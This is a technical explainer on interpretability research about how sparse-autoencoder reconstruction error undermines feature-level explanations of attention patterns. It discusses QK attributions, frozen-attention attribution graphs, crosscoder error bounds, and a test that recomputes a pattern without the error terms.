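An SAE expresses the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and the reconstruction error. If the analyst holds the divisor in layer normalisation at its original value, the heads' input splits the same way:

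$$u_i = f_i + b_i + \eta_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the sum of the active features, $b_i$ the bias and $\eta_i$ the error, all after normalisation. With the matrix $M = W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d}$ from the Lipschitz bound, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = (f_j + b_j + \eta_j)^\top M\,(f_i + b_i + \eta_i) .$$

Multiplying out gives nine groups of terms. The table counts the terms in each group for an SAE with 64 active features per token:

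| | Key features | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query features | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |
| Query bias | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Query error | 64 | 1 | 1 |

The terms in the five groups in the last row and last column all involve a reconstruction error. They are only 131 of the 4,356 terms, but they can make up a much larger share of the attention score.

Kamath and colleagues call this expansion a QK attribution. They sort its terms by magnitude and read the largest ones. Each term pairs a query-side component with a key-side component. If both components are features, the analyst can look up which texts activate them, but an error can't be looked up this way.

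A short error vector can produce one of the largest terms. For a given query, a key-side component adds to the score its length times the score gain times the cosine of its angle to $g_i$. If the gain is 1, a feature contribution of length 15 with a cosine of 0.05 adds 0.75, while an error of length 1.5 along $g_i$ adds 1.5. The expansion also splits the reconstruction into dozens of features but keeps the error whole, so a single error term may combine the effects of many missing features. Effects with opposite signs may cancel, leaving the term close to zero even though the SAE has missed several features that the head uses.

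The softmax can remove some of the nine groups. In a GPT-2-style head, if every token had the same divisor, each of the three groups with the key bias would add the same amount to every key's score. These groups would then cancel, including the one that contains the query error. But a first token with massive activations has a far larger divisor, which shrinks the SAE's bias there, so the groups can fail to cancel between the first token and the rest.

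### Why explaining a score may not explain the pattern

A high score attracts attention only if the other positions score lower. An analyst can therefore account for most of a score and still be wrong about why the head attends to that token. In this invented example, a query can attend to two names:

| Contribution to the score | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature terms for being a name | 5.0 | 5.0 |
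| Feature terms for being the subject | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Terms that contain an error | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total score | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Attention weight without the error terms | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The head attends mostly to B. The largest contribution to B's score comes from its being a name, but A is a name too, so this can't explain why B gets more attention than A. The feature terms supply 5 of the 7 points in B's score, yet on their own they would send most of the attention to A.

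Kamath and colleagues compute the terms at every position, including negative ones that keep attention away, but they acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter and must look for them by hand. Ranking the differences between the attended token's terms and those of the highest-scoring other token would be an improvement, because the terms they share would cancel. Even this could miss the combined effect of many lower-scoring tokens.

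Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give examples of such competition in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head and looked for rules that predict when its features activate. One feature responds to "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature's activation drops. The score for "://" may be unchanged, so an analyst looking only at that score would not see why the activation dropped.

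Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a rule of this kind also contained such a distractor. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect in the first attention layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of the text. The average activation fell further as they added more copies.

### QK attributions in practice

To make use of an explained pattern, an analyst also needs to know what the head passed on. For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature at position $s$ and a target feature at position $t$ in the next layer:

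$$z_s z_t\,\big(w_t^\top W_O W_V\, w_s\big)\,A_{ts} .$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the feature activations, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are their dictionary directions. The attention weight $A_{ts}$ is held fixed, and the QK attribution then explains the score it is computed from.

This calculation requires features at every layer. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Placing features at each layer limits every link to one attention layer. Kamath and colleagues use residual-stream SAEs to provide these features because the alternatives accumulated more error. However, this choice means that attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt under study.

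In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question names red instead. The researchers expected it to work out the banana's colour and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, two sets of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". In the "concordance heads", yellow features in the query combined with banana features in the key raise the attention score, while red features lower it. The "discordance heads" do the reverse. Each set passes on different information, which leads to "Yes" or "No".

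To test this account, the researchers took the question about yellow and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one feature for red and weakening one for yellow. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even with a moderate intervention. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention.

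The experiment is good evidence that these features can redirect the heads. It doesn't show that features account for the whole pattern, because steering a few features normally leaves the rest of the query in place, including the SAE's error. Kamath and colleagues also don't report the overall share of the attention scores that comes from error terms.

In another example, the error stopped the analysis. Asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the model chose 1945, labelled B. The heads responsible attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score came from the query's bias, so these heads seem to favour correct answers in any context. Features that signal a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. The researchers confirmed the role of the "correct answer" feature by weakening it at option B and adding it to the wrong options.

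They then asked how the model had recognised the correct answer. The graph showed contributions from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the mechanism further. They had explained where the heads attended, but only part of how the model computed the feature the heads attended to.

### What frozen patterns make possible and what they hide

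Earlier attribution graphs used the recorded attention pattern and did not explain it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to a diffusion model, explains that the replacement model for a single input keeps the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values and adds each transcoder's recorded error back to its output.

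With the patterns frozen, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt. But this isn't evidence that the features are adequate, because adding back the error would make the outputs match with any transcoder, however poor.

Researchers therefore measure how much of a graph depends on errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a replacement score, the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the predicted token that passes through no error nodes. Its method, which shares 360 active features per token among the layers, scored 0.04 higher on 100 prompts than giving each layer a fixed number.

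However, when attention patterns are frozen, no path in the graph passes through a query or a key. If a head attended to a token because of something the transcoders had missed, the replacement score would not include that influence. A graph can therefore have a high score even if the features don't explain the attention patterns.

Freezing patterns can also hide compensation between heads. On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Removing the feature made the model predict generic aunt names instead. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to the token when earlier ones stop.

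Explaining the patterns afterwards may take a lot of work in an ordinary model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compares the attribution graphs of a model trained to use sparser attention with those of ordinary GPT-2. To account for 90% of a typical link between features, the ordinary model needed 16.1 times as many query–key pairs and 3.4 times as many heads as the sparser one. Each pair has its own nine groups of terms.

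### How other accounts treat the error

Liu and Deng write the residual stream as the reconstruction plus the error but analyse only the reconstruction, so none of the four groups of terms includes the error. They justify this by arguing that a well-trained SAE captures most of the systematic structure. However, Engels and colleagues found that the error also has systematic structure.

Their simulated attention differs even more from a real attention pattern, because it ignores how active each feature is and applies the softmax over all the features in the dictionary instead of the positions in a text. It shows which features would get the most attention from a head if the softmax compared them all directly. In a real text, the softmax compares tokens, each with many active features.

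Liu and Deng also normalise each feature separately, and they checked how much this matters in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. Ranking features by attention scores gave nearly the same order with and without normalisation, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the layer. Neither this check nor their ablations test the effect of omitting the error. The ablations subtract one feature from the residual stream and leave the error in place, so they show how a feature changes an existing pattern, but not whether the features alone would have produced it.

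Friedman and colleagues omit what they call the irreducible error because they think their analysis does not depend on it. They tested their rules by predicting whether a feature in a head's output was active, using equal numbers of strongly active and inactive examples. About 100 rules of the simplest kind, such as "then" preceded by "If", were enough to describe most features well.

The rules worked less well in later layers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE features may be part of the reason. The omitted error could also contribute, as could the rules themselves, which use only one feature at each token to determine the match. A test based only on output features can't separate these causes, because the rules could predict the output correctly without reproducing the attention pattern.

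Lee and colleagues make the unexplained part visible. They use no SAE, so their remainder is not a reconstruction error. In the task with objects in labelled boxes, they split the query into a part for the object's place in the list, a part for its identity and whatever is left:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}} .$$

The scores split into the same three parts, which add up exactly to the original scores. If the directions for order and identity overlap, the shared part counts towards order, because the researchers remove the order part first.

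The split between order and identity is shown for only one example, with no average for the unexplained share. In that example, identity seemed to matter more than order, though it also takes up more dimensions. The order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part another, which might have gone unnoticed in the attention weights. Some of the scores are also left unexplained, and judging how much this matters would require comparing the remainder across boxes.

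*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also uses no replacement model. Its method uses a single run to find the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another.

The most demanding approach is to prove a limit on the damage the error can do. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts this with a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs several layers from one shared list of features. The goal is to use these features to prove that a model performs well, with less computation than running it on every example.

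Their proof follows the error through the layers. If the error entering a layer has length at most $\varepsilon$ and the layer's Lipschitz constant is $K$, the error leaving it is at most

$$K\varepsilon + \text{the mismatch at this layer},$$

where the mismatch is the difference between what the layer computes from the reconstruction and what the crosscoder reconstructs for its output. These limits multiply. With a constant of 5 in each of four layers, for example, the limit on the initial error would grow 625-fold.

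The researchers tried this on a four-layer model that writes short stories. They obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to be informative. The features also became less adequate with depth. The reconstruction recovered more than 0.9 of the loss on average in the first layer and only 0.13 in the last.

For attention, the proof is unfinished. The researchers subtract the average activation at each position and let the crosscoder represent only the difference. Each query and key then has a mean part, marked with a bar, and a part specific to the text, marked with a prime. Up to the usual scaling, the score is

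$$\bar q_i\cdot\bar k_j \;+\; \bar q_i\cdot k'_j \;+\; q'_i\cdot\bar k_j \;+\; q'_i\cdot k'_j .$$

The first product depends only on the two positions and shows, for instance, whether the head attends more to recent tokens. The second shows which tokens the head attends to more, whatever the query. The third is usually almost equal for all keys, so most of it cancels in the softmax. The last contains the matches between particular tokens, and it can be split further into pairs of features. In one example, a single pair was much stronger than any other, which gives the researchers some hope that a short list of pairs could approximate a whole attention layer.

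These four products describe only the reconstruction, so they leave out the reconstruction error. Including it again would add five products, for a total of nine, and a complete proof would have to bound their effect. The researchers have also not yet dealt with layer normalisation or the values that the heads pass on.

### Recomputing the pattern without the error

An analyst can test a feature-level explanation without such a proof. For one query, the analyst adds up the four error-free groups of terms at every position the query can attend to, applies the softmax and compares the result with the original pattern. In the example with two names, total variation would be 0.55, and the most-attended token would change from B to A. The calculation needs only activations from the original run, so it takes little compute and can be done for every pattern an explanation relies on.

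If the patterns differ, restoring the error only in the query or only in the keys shows where the missing information lies. The test must include every visible position, even attention sinks and minor tokens. It holds the normalisation divisor fixed, so it can't replace a splice for measuring how the model behaves when it runs on reconstructions.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes QK diagonalisation, a method that builds a similar comparison into training. They point out that SAEs on attention outputs can't explain how patterns form, even in principle. Their method passes a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and lets each query feature interact only with its matching key feature. It adds up the resulting scores, applies the softmax and penalises the squared difference from the original pattern. It starts from one head's queries and keys,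 whereas the MATS dictionaries start from the residual stream. They present this as preliminary work.

Most explanations include only a few of the largest terms, so the analyst should repeat the test with those terms alone. If all the feature terms together reproduce the pattern but those few do not, the explanation has left out features the SAE found. If the full set does not reproduce the pattern, no list of that SAE's features can completely explain it on that prompt.
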